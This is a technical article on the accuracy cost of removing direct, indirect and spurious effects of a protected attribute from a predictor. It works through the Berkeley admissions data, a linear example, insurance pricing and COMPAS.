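# The accuracy cost of removing direct, indirect and spurious effects from a predictor

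## How a protected attribute reaches a prediction, and how accuracy loss is measured

A predictor is a rule, usually learned from past records, that estimates something unknown about a person, such as a future salary or the chance of repaying a loan. Its average estimates often differ between men and women, or between racial groups. Researchers in causal fairness try to trace these differences to their sources. A protected attribute, such as gender or race, may influence the prediction directly or through mediators, which are variables such as education or occupation that the attribute can influence and that in turn influence the outcome. Part of a difference may instead come from confounders, which are background factors such as age that correlate with the attribute but are not caused by it.

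Removing a direct, indirect or spurious effect from a predictor usually makes it less accurate, because the predictor then makes less use of information that helps forecast the recorded outcome. The size of this loss also matters legally, since US employment law may allow a practice with unequal effects if it is a business necessity. Measuring the loss requires definitions of each effect and of the loss itself.

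### The Berkeley admissions

The usual first example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, the university decided on 12,763 applications and admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. Peter Bickel and two co-authors investigated the gap in 1975 and found no significant difference between the sexes within each department (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into.

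Most later work uses a smaller extract, covering the 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give the admission rates there as 45.5% for men and 30.4% for women. The figure for men seems to be a slip. The counts in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the reference page for the dataset in the statistics software R, are 1,198 of 2,691 men and 557 of 1,835 women, which makes 44.5% and 30.4%, a gap of 14 percentage points. A teaching page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, has the breakdown by department; in the table its counts of applicants appear as shares of all the men and of all the women:

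| Department | Share of men who applied there | Share of women who applied there | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 21% | 1% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 12% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 15% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 7% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 14% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 133 of the 1,835 women applied to either one. Sex has a direct effect on admission if two applications to the same department, identical except for the applicant's sex, would receive different decisions. It has an indirect effect, with department as the mediator, if it changes which department a person applies to and that department changes the chance of admission.

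The overall gap between groups does not show how much of it is direct and how much is indirect. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with two invented universities. At both, half the applicants are men, and men choose a science department with probability 0.7, while women choose one with probability 0.5. The first university ignores sex and admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants. Men's extra 0.2 probability of choosing science, times the 0.7 difference in admission rates, gives a gap of 14 percentage points, all of it indirect. The second university ignores the department and admits 10% of women and 24% of men, which also gives a gap of 14 points, all of it direct. Admission records by department would easily distinguish the two cases.

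### The standard fairness model

Real datasets have many variables, and drawing a causal arrow between every pair takes more knowledge than most analysts have. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore sort the variables into a template, the standard fairness model:

- X, the protected attribute, with two values x₀ and x₁;
- Z, the confounders, which correlate with X but which X does not influence;
- W, the mediators, which X may influence;
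- Y, the outcome.

X and Z may each influence W and Y, and W may influence Y. The prediction, Ŷ, is a function of X, Z and W. Z and W may each contain several variables or none, and the template does not specify the causal order within either group. For a salary predictor with sex as X, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) puts age, race and nationality in Z, and family status, education and information about the job in W. In the Berkeley case, W is the department and Z is empty.

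The effects compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A counterfactual is a value that would have occurred otherwise, such as the salary a person would have had if their sex had been different and everything that sex does not influence had stayed the same. In a causal model, each variable follows from an equation whose inputs are other variables and individual background factors, such as a person's natural inclination towards science. We compute the counterfactual by keeping the person's background factors, replacing the equation for X with a fixed value, and recomputing everything downstream. For example, if changing X changes the department, the new department goes into the equation for admission.

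Y(x₁) is the outcome when X is set to x₁, and W(x₀) denotes the mediators when X is set to x₀. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome when the equation for Y receives x₁ directly, but the mediators keep the values they would have had under x₀. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, described this for Berkeley as an experiment in which the women keep their choice of department but put "male" on the application form.

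### The three effects

With E[ ] for an average over the population (for a yes-or-no outcome, a probability), the definitions are as follows.

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₁)]

Natural spurious effect: NSE(x) = E[Y | X = x] − E[Y(x)]

The direct effect is the change in Y when X switches from x₀ to x₁ in the equation for Y alone. The indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays at x₁ in that equation and the mediators switch from their values under x₁ to their values under x₀. Because this switch runs in the opposite direction to the first, a mediator that favours group x₁ produces a negative NIE.

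The spurious effect compares people who have X = x with the whole population after setting everyone's X to x. Suppose pay is £500 for each year of age and sex has no influence on pay. Half the workforce are men, with an average age of 42, and half are women, with an average age of 40. Setting everyone's sex to male changes nobody's age, so average pay would be £20,500. The actual men earn £21,000 on average, so their spurious effect is +£500. By the same reasoning, the women's is −£500.

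These quantities add up to the group gap, the difference between the two groups' averages, which some papers call total variation. Subtracting NIE from NDE cancels the mixed term and leaves E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)], the whole causal effect of X. Adding the difference between the two spurious effects turns each of those counterfactual averages into an observed one:

E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀] = NDE − NIE + NSE(x₁) − NSE(x₀)

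In the pay example, the first two terms are zero and the spurious terms give 500 − (−500) = £1,000, which is the difference between men's and women's average pay. The same definitions apply to a predictor, with Ŷ in place of Y.

Nobody observes the mixed outcome Y(x₁, W(x₀)), so its average has to come from a formula. Chiappa and Gillam derive it for the case with a measured confounder:

E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] = Σ E[Y | x₁, w, z] · P(w | x₀, z) · P(z), summed over all values w and z.

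All three factors on the right can be computed from the data. The formula and all the estimates of these effects below assume no hidden confounding, meaning that no unmeasured factor influences more than one of X, W and Y.

For Berkeley, with women as x₀ and men as x₁, we can estimate the direct effect by applying the men's admission rate in each department to the number of women who applied there. This gives an overall admission rate of about 30.3% for women, compared with their actual rate of 30.4%. The direct effect is therefore close to zero, and the indirect effect accounts for nearly all of the 14-point gap.

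The answer is different if we start from the men. Applying the women's admission rates to the men's choice of departments would admit 51.5% of the men, seven points more than the actual 44.5%. The direct effect is now seven points in favour of women, so the department path must account for 21 points in the other direction to leave a gap of 14. Most of the difference between the two answers comes from department A, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, and which received a large share of the men's applications but a very small share of the women's. A direct effect therefore depends on the baseline, at least where the attribute's influence varies with the mediator.

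The natural direct effect is also an average, and Bhadane and colleagues note that it may be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. Here, the differences roughly cancel when averaged over the women's mix of departments, though they range from 20 points in favour of women in department A to four points in favour of men in department E.

### A linear example

To compare the costs of removing different effects it helps to have one case simple enough for exact arithmetic. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let

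W = X + noise

Y = X + W + noise

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of X and have mean 0 and variance 1. One may think of W as years of job experience beyond some norm and of Y as pay, in suitable units. There are no confounders.

W and Y both average 0 in group 0. In group 1, W averages 1 and Y averages 1 + 1 = 2, so the group gap is 2. Setting X to 1 in the equation for Y, while keeping W as it would be under X = 0, gives an average outcome of 1. The direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the indirect effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The gap is the direct effect minus the indirect effect, 1 − (−1) = 2, so each contributes 1. The choice of baseline does not matter here because the contributions of X and W add.

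The example is a special case of one in Plečko and Bareinboim, with every coefficient and variance equal to 1, except that predictors here may include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. The predictors in their paper are weighted sums of X and W without an intercept. When such a predictor can no longer use X, it also gets the general level of Y wrong, and this error is counted as part of the accuracy loss from the fairness constraint. The accuracy losses here therefore differ from those in their paper.

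### What a path-specific constraint requires

A path-specific constraint requires the attribute's effect on the prediction along a chosen path to be zero, or at least small. In the Berkeley case, a constraint on the direct path would allow a predictor to use the department but not to treat men and women differently within the same department.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's version, the designer names the set S of effects to remove, then looks for the function of X, Z and W with the lowest average loss among those that meet two conditions. Every effect in S must be zero for the prediction, and every other effect must be as large for the prediction as for the true outcome. Without the second condition, a fitting procedure barred from using X could put extra weight on W, which carries some information about X, and the indirect effect would grow while the direct one disappeared.

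These constraints have to hold on average over the population, not for each person. Chiappa and Gillam set a stricter standard, under which a decision is fair to an individual if it would be the same in a counterfactual world where the attribute differed only along the unfair paths. The differences in the Berkeley departments cancel out, which suggests that the two standards can differ widely.

Two better-known requirements do not distinguish between causal paths. Demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same for each group. An admissions rule based only on department would have no direct effect of sex but would still admit men at a much higher rate, so it would meet a direct-path constraint and fail demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their protected attribute had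 been different, with all the consequences of that difference. It therefore treats the attribute's whole causal influence as a problem. Chiappa and Gillam object that this is too strict for cases like Berkeley, where they do not consider the effect through department choice unfair. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates in the Berkeley case, but the implication depends on the absence of confounders. For example, a predictor that uses only age is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but its average predictions for men and women differ if the men are older.

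A predictor can pass both of these tests and still have direct and indirect effects. In the linear example, the prediction Ŷ = W − X has an average of 0 in both groups. Changing a person's X from 0 to 1 also raises their W by 1, so the prediction doesn't change and is counterfactually fair for every individual. But if two people have the same W, the one with X = 1 receives a prediction that is lower by 1. The direct effect is −1, the effect through W is +1, and the two cancel. Whether this is a defect or a sensible compensation depends on how one judges the path through W, but a constraint on the direct path forbids it in either case.

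### Excess loss

The unconstrained predictor is the most accurate one available when no fairness requirement applies. Excess loss is the increase in prediction error that a constraint causes. If L measures the error of a single prediction and Ŷ_S is the best predictor without the effects in S, then

excess loss = E[L(Ŷ_S, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ, Y)]

where Ŷ is the unconstrained predictor. One can equally compare two constrained predictors, say one without the direct effect and one without the direct and the indirect effect, and read off what the additional constraint costs.

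For numerical outcomes the usual L is the squared error, (Y − Ŷ)². The unconstrained predictor is then the average outcome among people with the same X, Z and W, which we can call m. The mistakes that m still makes are uncorrelated with anything one could compute from X, Z and W, and it follows that for any other predictor f based on the same inputs

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²]

The excess loss is the last term, the average squared distance between the constrained predictions and the best ones. It does not include the noise in Y. Some papers report the square root of the mean squared error, which is in the same units as the outcome. On that scale, a rise in mean squared error from 1 to 1.21 becomes a rise from 1 to 1.1.

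For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, a common measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the excess loss is the fall in AUROC. A fall from 0.80 to 0.78 means that out of 100 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the model puts about two fewer in the right order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could greatly increase the squared error. The constraint that reduces accuracy most may therefore differ between the two measures.

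Neither kind of loss can be negative for the best possible predictors. For squared error, the loss is an average of squares, which is never below zero. More generally, every predictor that satisfies a constraint was already available without it, so the best constrained predictor cannot beat the best unconstrained one. For AUROC, the best unconstrained predictor ranks people by their true probability of a positive outcome given X, Z and W.

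Some studies find that fairness constraints barely reduce accuracy, or even improve it. Plečko and Bareinboim give two reasons. First, many of these studies impose other kinds of constraint, such as equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so the accuracy loss can be negligible where prediction is good. But a perfect predictor can violate a path-specific constraint, because if the outcome contains a direct effect that the constraint forbids, a perfect prediction contains it too. Second, some studies require calibration, meaning that predicted frequencies match actual ones. Correcting a badly calibrated model can improve accuracy by keeping it from overfitting to accidents of the training sample, but in that case the original model was not the best possible one. The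 argument that a constraint cannot improve accuracy also assumes that both predictors have the same inputs and the same record of outcomes.

In the linear example, the unconstrained predictor is Ŷ = X + W. It reproduces the whole gap of 2. Its mean squared error is 1, which is the variance of the noise in Y and the lowest error any predictor based on X and W can achieve.

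## Removing the direct effect, and why it often costs little

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) gives an exact formula for the excess squared-error loss under an average constraint. Such a constraint has to hold over the population as a whole but not for each person.

### The cost formula

Let m be the unconstrained predictor, as before, and let Δ be the effect that X has on m along the forbidden path. The best predictor whose effect along that path is zero has

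excess loss = Δ² / E[G²]

G is the gradient of the constraint. It has a value for each person, which measures how much the effect changes if that person's prediction changes. For the natural direct effect, the values are

G = −1 / P(X = 0 | Z) for people with X = 0

G = 1 / P(X = 1 | Z) × P(W | X = 0, Z) / P(W | X = 1, Z) for people with X = 1

The natural direct effect depends on what members of group 1 would receive if they had the mediators of group 0, so the ratio in the second line gives more weight to members of group 1 whose mediators are typical of group 0. With these weights, the direct effect of any predictor f is the average of G × f. G averages zero, so E[G²] is its variance.

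The formula follows in a few lines. The average of G × m is Δ, and for a constrained predictor f the average of G × f must be zero, so the changes have to satisfy E[G(m − f)] = Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an average product is never larger than the product of the two average squares. Hence Δ² ≤ E[G²] · E[(m − f)²], and the last factor is the excess loss. The two sides are equal when the change in each person's prediction is proportional to G, which gives the best constrained predictor:

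f = m − Δ · G / E[G²]

The loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect cuts the loss to a quarter. The variance of G describes how unevenly people influence the constraint. If a few kinds of people have a very large G, small changes to their predictions cancel the effect, and other people's predictions hardly change. If G is about the same size for everyone, all predictions have to change.

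Nabi and Benkeser illustrate this with a case that has no mediators, so the direct effect is the whole effect of X. A background variable Z is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and the chance of belonging to group 1 rises with Z from 12% to 88%. The best prediction is 0.5 + 0.2Z + 0.75X. Predicting for everyone as if they belonged to group 0 removes the effect but raises the mean squared error by 0.28, because half the population gets a prediction that is 0.75 too low. The best constrained predictor raises it by 0.10. It changes predictions most for people who are rare in their own group, namely members of group 1 with a low Z and members of group 0 with a high Z.

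For yes-or-no outcomes, Nabi and Benkeser also analyse log loss, which penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. For this loss, they derive an upper limit, rather than an exact figure, for how much the predictions have to change.

### A ceiling that needs only two numbers

The exact cost depends on the whole distribution of the mediators, but a ceiling on it needs only Δ and the share p of people with X = 1. Take the unconstrained predictor, lower every prediction in group 1 by (1 − p)Δ, and raise every prediction in group 0 by pΔ. This reduces the direct effect by exactly Δ, to zero. The average squared change is p(1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p)p²Δ², which simplifies to p(1 − p)Δ². The best constrained predictor is at least as good as this one, so

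excess loss ≤ p(1 − p)Δ² ≤ Δ²/4

This is the main reason why removing a direct effect often reduces accuracy only slightly. If the direct effect is a fifth of the outcome's standard deviation, removing it increases the mean squared error by at most 1% of the outcome's variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, removing a direct effect of 5 percentage points increases the error by at most 0.0006, on a scale where predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.25. Removing a direct effect of 40 points can increase it by 0.04, which is no longer negligible. Removal therefore has little effect on accuracy when the mediators and confounders already account for most of the group gap.

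The ceiling is an average over everyone, so it can be low even when the predictions for a small group change a lot. If group 1 is 5% of the population, the ceiling is below 0.05Δ², but the shift moves that group's predictions by 0.95Δ and the majority's by only 0.05Δ.

It also applies only to the average constraint. In the Berkeley admissions, with women as the baseline, the average direct effect is close to zero, and removing it barely reduces accuracy. A predictor that treats men and women alike within each of the six departments loses slightly more accuracy, because the differences between the sexes no longer cancel across departments. I calculate from the admission rates by department that mean squared error rises by only about 0.001, mostly because of department A.

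Shifting the predictions for whole groups up or down does not change an effect that runs through a mediator, so this argument does not put an upper limit on the accuracy lost by removing the indirect effect alone.

### Three predictors without a direct effect

In the linear example, W = X + noise and Y = X + W + noise. The unconstrained predictor is X + W, and the direct effect is 1. The two groups are the same size, so the ceiling is 0.25. Here are three ways to remove the direct effect.

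If we drop X, keep the weight of W at 1, and choose the intercept to keep the average prediction right, the predictor is W + 0.5. Compared with the best predictor, it is 0.5 too low in group 1 and 0.5 too high in group 0, so the excess loss is 0.5² = 0.25. The gap between the groups falls from 2 to 1, and the remaining gap runs through W.

If we drop X and refit, the predictor becomes 1.2W + 0.4. W has variance 1.25 and covariance 0.25 with X, so X is higher by 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 on average for each additional unit of W, and the regression adds this 0.2 to the weight of W. The predictor misses only the part of X that is not predictable from W, which has variance 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The group gap is 1.2 instead of the intended 1.

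If we impose only the average constraint, the excess loss depends on the shape of the noise, which we assume is normal. G is −2 for everyone in group 0 and 2e^(0.5 − W) in group 1, where it is largest for people with little experience. The average of G² is 4 in group 0 and 4e in group 1, or 2 + 2e ≈ 7.44 overall, so the excess loss is 1/7.44 ≈ 0.13.

| Predictor | Group gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
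| Unconstrained: X + W | 2 | 0 |
| Weight of W kept at 1: W + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| X dropped, W refitted: 1.2W + 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Average constraint only | 1.46 | 0.13 |

Predictors that lose less accuracy leave more of the gap. The one that meets only the average constraint still gives different predictions for members of the two groups with the same experience. At W = 1, it predicts 1.84 for a member of group 1 and 1.27 for a member of group 0. At W = −1, the prediction is lower for group 1, at −1.21, than for group 0, at −0.73. The constraint requires only that these differences cancel when averaged over the experience of group 0, and they do.

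Plečko and Bareinboim's definition also requires the effect through W to stay as large as it is in the true outcome. Any predictor that meets both conditions has a gap of 1, so it must narrow the unconstrained gap by 1. Shifting each group's predictions by a constant does this with the smallest increase in loss, 0.25. W + 0.5 is therefore the best predictor under their full definition, and the other two have lower loss only because they let the effect through W grow.

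These increases in error are all fairly large next to the unconstrained error of 1, because the example's direct effect is as large as the standard deviation of the noise. With a direct effect of 0.2, they would be 0.010, 0.008 and 0.005.

### How proxies take over

A proxy is a variable that carries information about the protected attribute. In the refitted predictor 1.2W + 0.4, 1 of the 1.2 is there because experience (W) raises pay, and the other 0.2 is there because experience is a proxy for a person's group. Refitting makes the predictor more accurate by bringing back a fifth of the direct difference between the groups through W.

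The better W is as a proxy for X, the more of X's effect it picks up after refitting, and the less accuracy is lost. Suppose people within each group differ less in experience, so that the noise in W has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. Dropping X and refitting then gives W a weight of 1.5 and raises the error by only 0.125. With a variance of 0.01, the weight is 1.96 and the error rises by just under 0.01. The group gap is then 1.96, almost the original 2. So if dropping an attribute barely reduces accuracy, the attribute may have hardly mattered, or other variables may have replaced it almost perfectly, and one cannot tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

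A test for a direct effect does not detect the problem either, because the refitted predictor gives the same prediction to any two people with the same W. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) point out in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* that constraining the direct effect to zero in a linear regression is the same as leaving the attribute out.

Nabi and Shpitser also used the Adult dataset, which contains census records of 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to remove the direct effect of sex together with its effect through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status were set as for a man. Leaving sex out of the model kept the accuracy at 82% but did not remove this effect.

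### Averaging the attribute out

A simple remedy for proxy take-over is to fit the model with X included, so that W's weight reflects only its own effect. Each person's X is then replaced at prediction time with an average over both values, using the same proportions for everyone. In the linear example, the fitted model is X + W, and averaging over X gives W + 0.5.

Dropping and averaging use the same fitted function m(x, w) and differ only in the weights:

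dropping X: Σ m(x, w) · P(x | w), summed over the values of x

averaging X out: Σ m(x, w) · P(x), summed over the values of x

P(x | w) is in effect a guess at the person's group based on their other characteristics, while P(x) is the same for everyone. The two predictors are the same if the other variables carry no information about X, or if X makes no difference to m.

Averaging can never have a lower squared error than dropping, since dropping and refitting gives the best predictor based on W. Averaging's extra error, 0.05 in the linear example, is the accuracy lost by no longer using W to guess the group.

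The idea is older than most of the causal fairness literature. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) considered settings where the law forbids the use of race, gender or age, but the use of correlated variables such as postcodes and credit scores is disputed. They proposed a method that eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a ban on the disputed variables. The advantage is large in the linear example, where banning W as well as X would leave only a constant prediction, with an excess loss of 2, eight times that of averaging.

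Another approach, from Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou's *Counterfactual fairness*, adds a penalty to the training objective to stop the model from learning the controlled direct effect, which is the difference the attribute makes when all other variables are held fixed. The model needs the attribute during training but not to make predictions. The paper reports small reductions in performance on synthetic data, the Adult data and a commercial credit-risk dataset.

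### Insurance prices

The difference between dropping and averaging matters in practice to insurers. A European directive prohibits them from using gender to set prices, and a Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. But an insurer that leaves gender out can still partly infer it from other information about the customer.

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the price that results from dropping the attribute the "unawareness price" and the one that results from averaging it out the "discrimination-free price". It mentions Pope and Sydnor's work as a forerunner. It uses "indirect discrimination" to mean inferring gender from other variables, not an effect through mediators. If gender influences smoking and smoking raises claims, the discrimination-free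 price therefore still contains that effect.

They tested both prices on 100,000 invented health insurance policies, for which the true expected number of claims is known. Claims depend on age, smoking and gender. Women make up 45% of the customers but 80% of the smokers, so smoking status is a good predictor of gender. By their equations, a woman of 30 makes about 75% more claims than a man of 30 with the same smoking status.

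Lindholm and colleagues measured the loss by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is how far the distribution of claims implied by each price is from the true distribution. In thousandths, the loss was 6.3 when gender was dropped and 7.9, or 25% more, when it was averaged out. With prices from a fitted neural network instead of the true equations, the losses were 6.8 and 8.5. The same network had a loss of about 0.3 when it could use gender. Removing gender therefore added far more loss than imperfect fitting did, and most of that loss came from ignoring gender rather than from blocking the proxy. They add that the effect on particular groups of customers may be larger than the average, and that it differs between companies because their customers differ.

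Averaging requires knowing the protected attribute to fit the model, so Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that also predicts gender where it is missing. When they deleted gender at random from 70% of the policies, this network came within 0.30 thousandths of the true discrimination-free price, compared with 0.55 thousandths for a network trained only on the complete records.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, considered the case where a trusted third party holds a deliberately noisy version of the attribute. Each record shows the true gender with a certain probability, and otherwise the wrong one. Their method fits a separate price function for each gender, corrects for the known rate of false entries, and then averages the two functions. In a simulation with 5,000 policies, the estimated prices became slightly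 worse when the share of true entries fell from 90% to 80%, and much worse at 70%. At 50% the entries would contain no information about gender. If the insurer has to estimate this share, underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

Their simulation also shows that removing a direct effect can greatly increase the error. Women cost 120 more than men of the same age and smoking status, and 320 more between the ages of 20 and 40. The noise has a standard deviation of only 40, so the unconstrained mean squared error is 40² = 1,600. These numbers and the shares of women among smokers and non-smokers imply that dropping gender adds at least 2,800 to the error and averaging it out adds at least 3,500. The increase from averaging is 27% larger than the increase from dropping. This is close to Lindholm and colleagues' 25%, as expected, since Zhang and colleagues use the same proportions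 of women and smokers.

### Two tests with real records

An early test on real data used COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had obtained the records of more than 11,000 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Nabi and Shpitser predicted which of the Black and white defendants would reoffend within two years. They treated prior convictions as a legitimate mediator and tried to remove only the direct effect of race.

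They used a model that combines many small decision trees. Without a constraint, the direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, so the predicted odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if a white defendant were Black and had the same prior convictions. To constrain it, they rejected every candidate model with an odds ratio outside 0.95 to 1.05. Test accuracy was 67.8% without the constraint, 66.4% with it, and 64.0% when they dropped race from the model.

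As in the linear example, the constrained model loses less accuracy than the model without race. In that example, the accuracy loss was 0.13 under the average constraint and 0.20 when X was dropped. An ideal constrained predictor should be at least as accurate as an ideal predictor without race, because a model without race has no direct effect and so already satisfies the constraint.

The size of the losses is harder to explain. An odds ratio of 1.3 moves a probability of 50% to about 57%, so dropping race should change most predictions by only a few percentage points. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the 50% line, and the predictions that cross it are close to 50% to begin with, so each crossing lowers expected accuracy only slightly. If race had about the same effect on everyone, a fall of 3.8 points would require roughly half of all predictions to cross the line. I suspect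 some of the fall comes from how the models were fitted or from chance in the test set, but the effect of race could also vary a lot between defendants. The paper gives one accuracy figure per model and no margin of error. Later work divides the loss on the COMPAS data among the causal paths.

Chiappa and Gillam provide a contrary case. They made the direct effect of sex strong by altering the Berkeley admissions data to favour men and disadvantage women within departments. Predicting admission from both department and sex was then 71.6% accurate. Removing the direct effect of sex, so that only department counted, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points to 67.9%.

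They also tried their own method, which infers hidden variables behind each applicant's data and predicts from a reconstructed version of the record. Because the bias affected both sexes, neither could serve as the neutral baseline, so they averaged over the two, which gave an accuracy of 67.1%. The department needed no correction here, but they passed it through the hidden variables anyway to see how much information the procedure would lose. It seems to lose very little. On their test set of 1,026 applicants, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about 1.5 points, so the 0.8-point difference may be chance. The 3.7 points measure how much better a predictor reproduces admission decisions if it is allowed to copy the bias that Chiappa and Gillam had put into them.

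## Removing effects through mediators, and why it often costs more

People in the same group differ in education, experience and choice of department, and these differences help predict their outcomes. A mediator therefore contains information about individuals as well as the average difference between groups. A predictor that ignores the mediator to block the indirect path loses both kinds of information.

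*Causal Fairness Analysis* describes two invented universities, each with a gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. The first ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Predicting 17% for everyone there removes the direct effect and raises the mean squared error by 0.07² = 0.0049. The second ignores sex and admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants. Giving everyone the same prediction there removes the indirect effect but raises the error by 0.1176. This increase is 24 times as large because the prediction no longer differs between science and arts applicants of the same sex.

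### Between-group and within-group parts

The excess loss is the average squared change in the predictions, m − f, where m is the unconstrained predictor and f the constrained one. We can split it into two parts:

excess loss = average of (mean change in the person's group)² + average variance of the change within groups

The first term is the between-group part and the second is the within-group part. If the groups are equal in size and the overall average prediction doesn't change, the between-group part is a quarter of the squared change in the group gap.

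In the linear example, W = X + noise, Y = X + W + noise, and the direct and indirect effects each contribute 1 to the gap of 2. If we remove the indirect effect by ignoring W and keeping the weight of X at 1, the best predictor is X + 0.5. Its mean squared error is 1.25 higher than that of X + W, because it leaves out W − 0.5. Of this increase, 0.25 comes from the difference in average experience (W) between the groups, and 1 comes from differences in experience within each group. Removing the equally large direct effect increases the error by only 0.25.

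| Predictor | Group gap | Between-group part | Within-group part | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed: W + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Indirect effect removed: X + 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both removed: 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W dropped, X refitted: 2X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing both effects reduces accuracy by more than 0.25 + 1.25, because closing a gap of 2 causes four times the between-group accuracy loss of narrowing it by 1.

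The last row does the reverse of dropping X and refitting W: it drops W and refits X. The weight of X rises from 1 to 2 because X now also captures the average difference in experience between the groups. Refitting recovers all of the between-group differences in experience but none of the individual differences within groups. The indirect effect is gone, but the direct effect has doubled and the gap is as large as before.

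More generally, suppose that X raises W by β on average, each unit of W raises Y by γ, and W has variance σ² within each group. With groups of equal size, ignoring W while keeping the weight of X costs

γ²β²/4 + γ²σ²

The appendix of Plečko and Bareinboim has the same two terms, but the first is twice as large because their predictors have no intercept. The gap through W is γβ, so the first term depends only on the size of the gap. The second term depends on how much W varies within groups and how strongly it predicts the outcome. It would be the same even if X barely influenced W.

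The Berkeley data have the same pattern. Predicting the overall admission rate of 38.8% for every applicant raises the mean squared error by about 0.042. Only 0.005 of this comes from removing the 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates. The other 0.037 comes from no longer distinguishing, among applicants of the same sex, between those who applied to easy departments and those who applied to hard ones. Treating men and women alike within each department raises the error by only about 0.001.

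### Why a linear predictor has to ignore the mediator

Since X raises W by β on average, any linear predictor a + bX + cW has a direct effect of b and an indirect effect of −cβ. Both effects are zero only if b and c are zero, which leaves only the constant a.

The constraint on the indirect effect forces c to zero by itself whenever β is nonzero, however small β is. A linear predictor has only one weight for W, which applies equally to the part of W that comes from X and the part specific to the individual.

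With several mediators, the weights can offset one another, but this also discards information. Chiappa and Gillam discuss a linear model with two mediators, M and L, where M influences L. They treat the effect through M as unfair but allow the attribute's own influence on L. An earlier method by Kilbertus and colleagues would give M a negative weight, equal in size to L's weight times M's influence on L. This cancels what M contributes through L, so the prediction loses all the individual information in M.

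Nabi and Shpitser's method loses even more accuracy in this model. It averages over both M and L, because M passes some of its unfair influence on to L, so everyone with the same attribute and confounders gets the same prediction. Blocking M therefore also removes the individual information in L, even though part of the attribute's influence on L was allowed.

### The price of an average constraint

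A nonlinear predictor whose indirect effect only has to be zero on average can keep some of the information in W. The loss of accuracy is again Δ²/E[G²], the squared effect divided by the average squared gradient, but the gradient G is different from the one for the direct effect.

Let p₀(w) and p₁(w) be the distributions of the mediator in the two groups, and suppose there are no confounders. The indirect effect of a predictor f is

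NIE(f) = Σ f(1, w) · [p₀(w) − p₁(w)], summed over the values of w

(For a continuous mediator, the sum becomes an integral.) To turn this into an average over actual people, we multiply and divide each term by P(X = 1) · p₁(w), the share of the population that belongs to group 1 and has the mediator value w. This gives NIE(f) = E[G · f], with

G = [p₀(W)/p₁(W) − 1] / P(X = 1) for people with X = 1

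G = 0 for people with X = 0

Group 0's predictions do not matter because the comparison keeps X at 1. Nabi and Benkeser derive the reverse case, in which X stays at 0 and only group 0's predictions change. If there are confounders, every probability in G is conditional on Z.

Squaring G and averaging gives E[G²] = χ²/P(X = 1), where

χ² = Σ [p₀(w)/p₁(w) − 1]² · p₁(w)

is the chi-square distance between the two groups' mediator distributions. It is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The cost is therefore

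excess loss = Δ² · P(X = 1) / χ²

The distance between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means that differ by δ is exp(δ²/σ²) − 1, a special case of a formula that *Floodgate* (2020) proves. In the linear example with normal noise, the distance is e − 1 ≈ 1.718, so the accuracy cost of removing the indirect effect is 0.5/1.718 ≈ 0.29, compared with 0.13 for removing the direct effect under the same kind of constraint.

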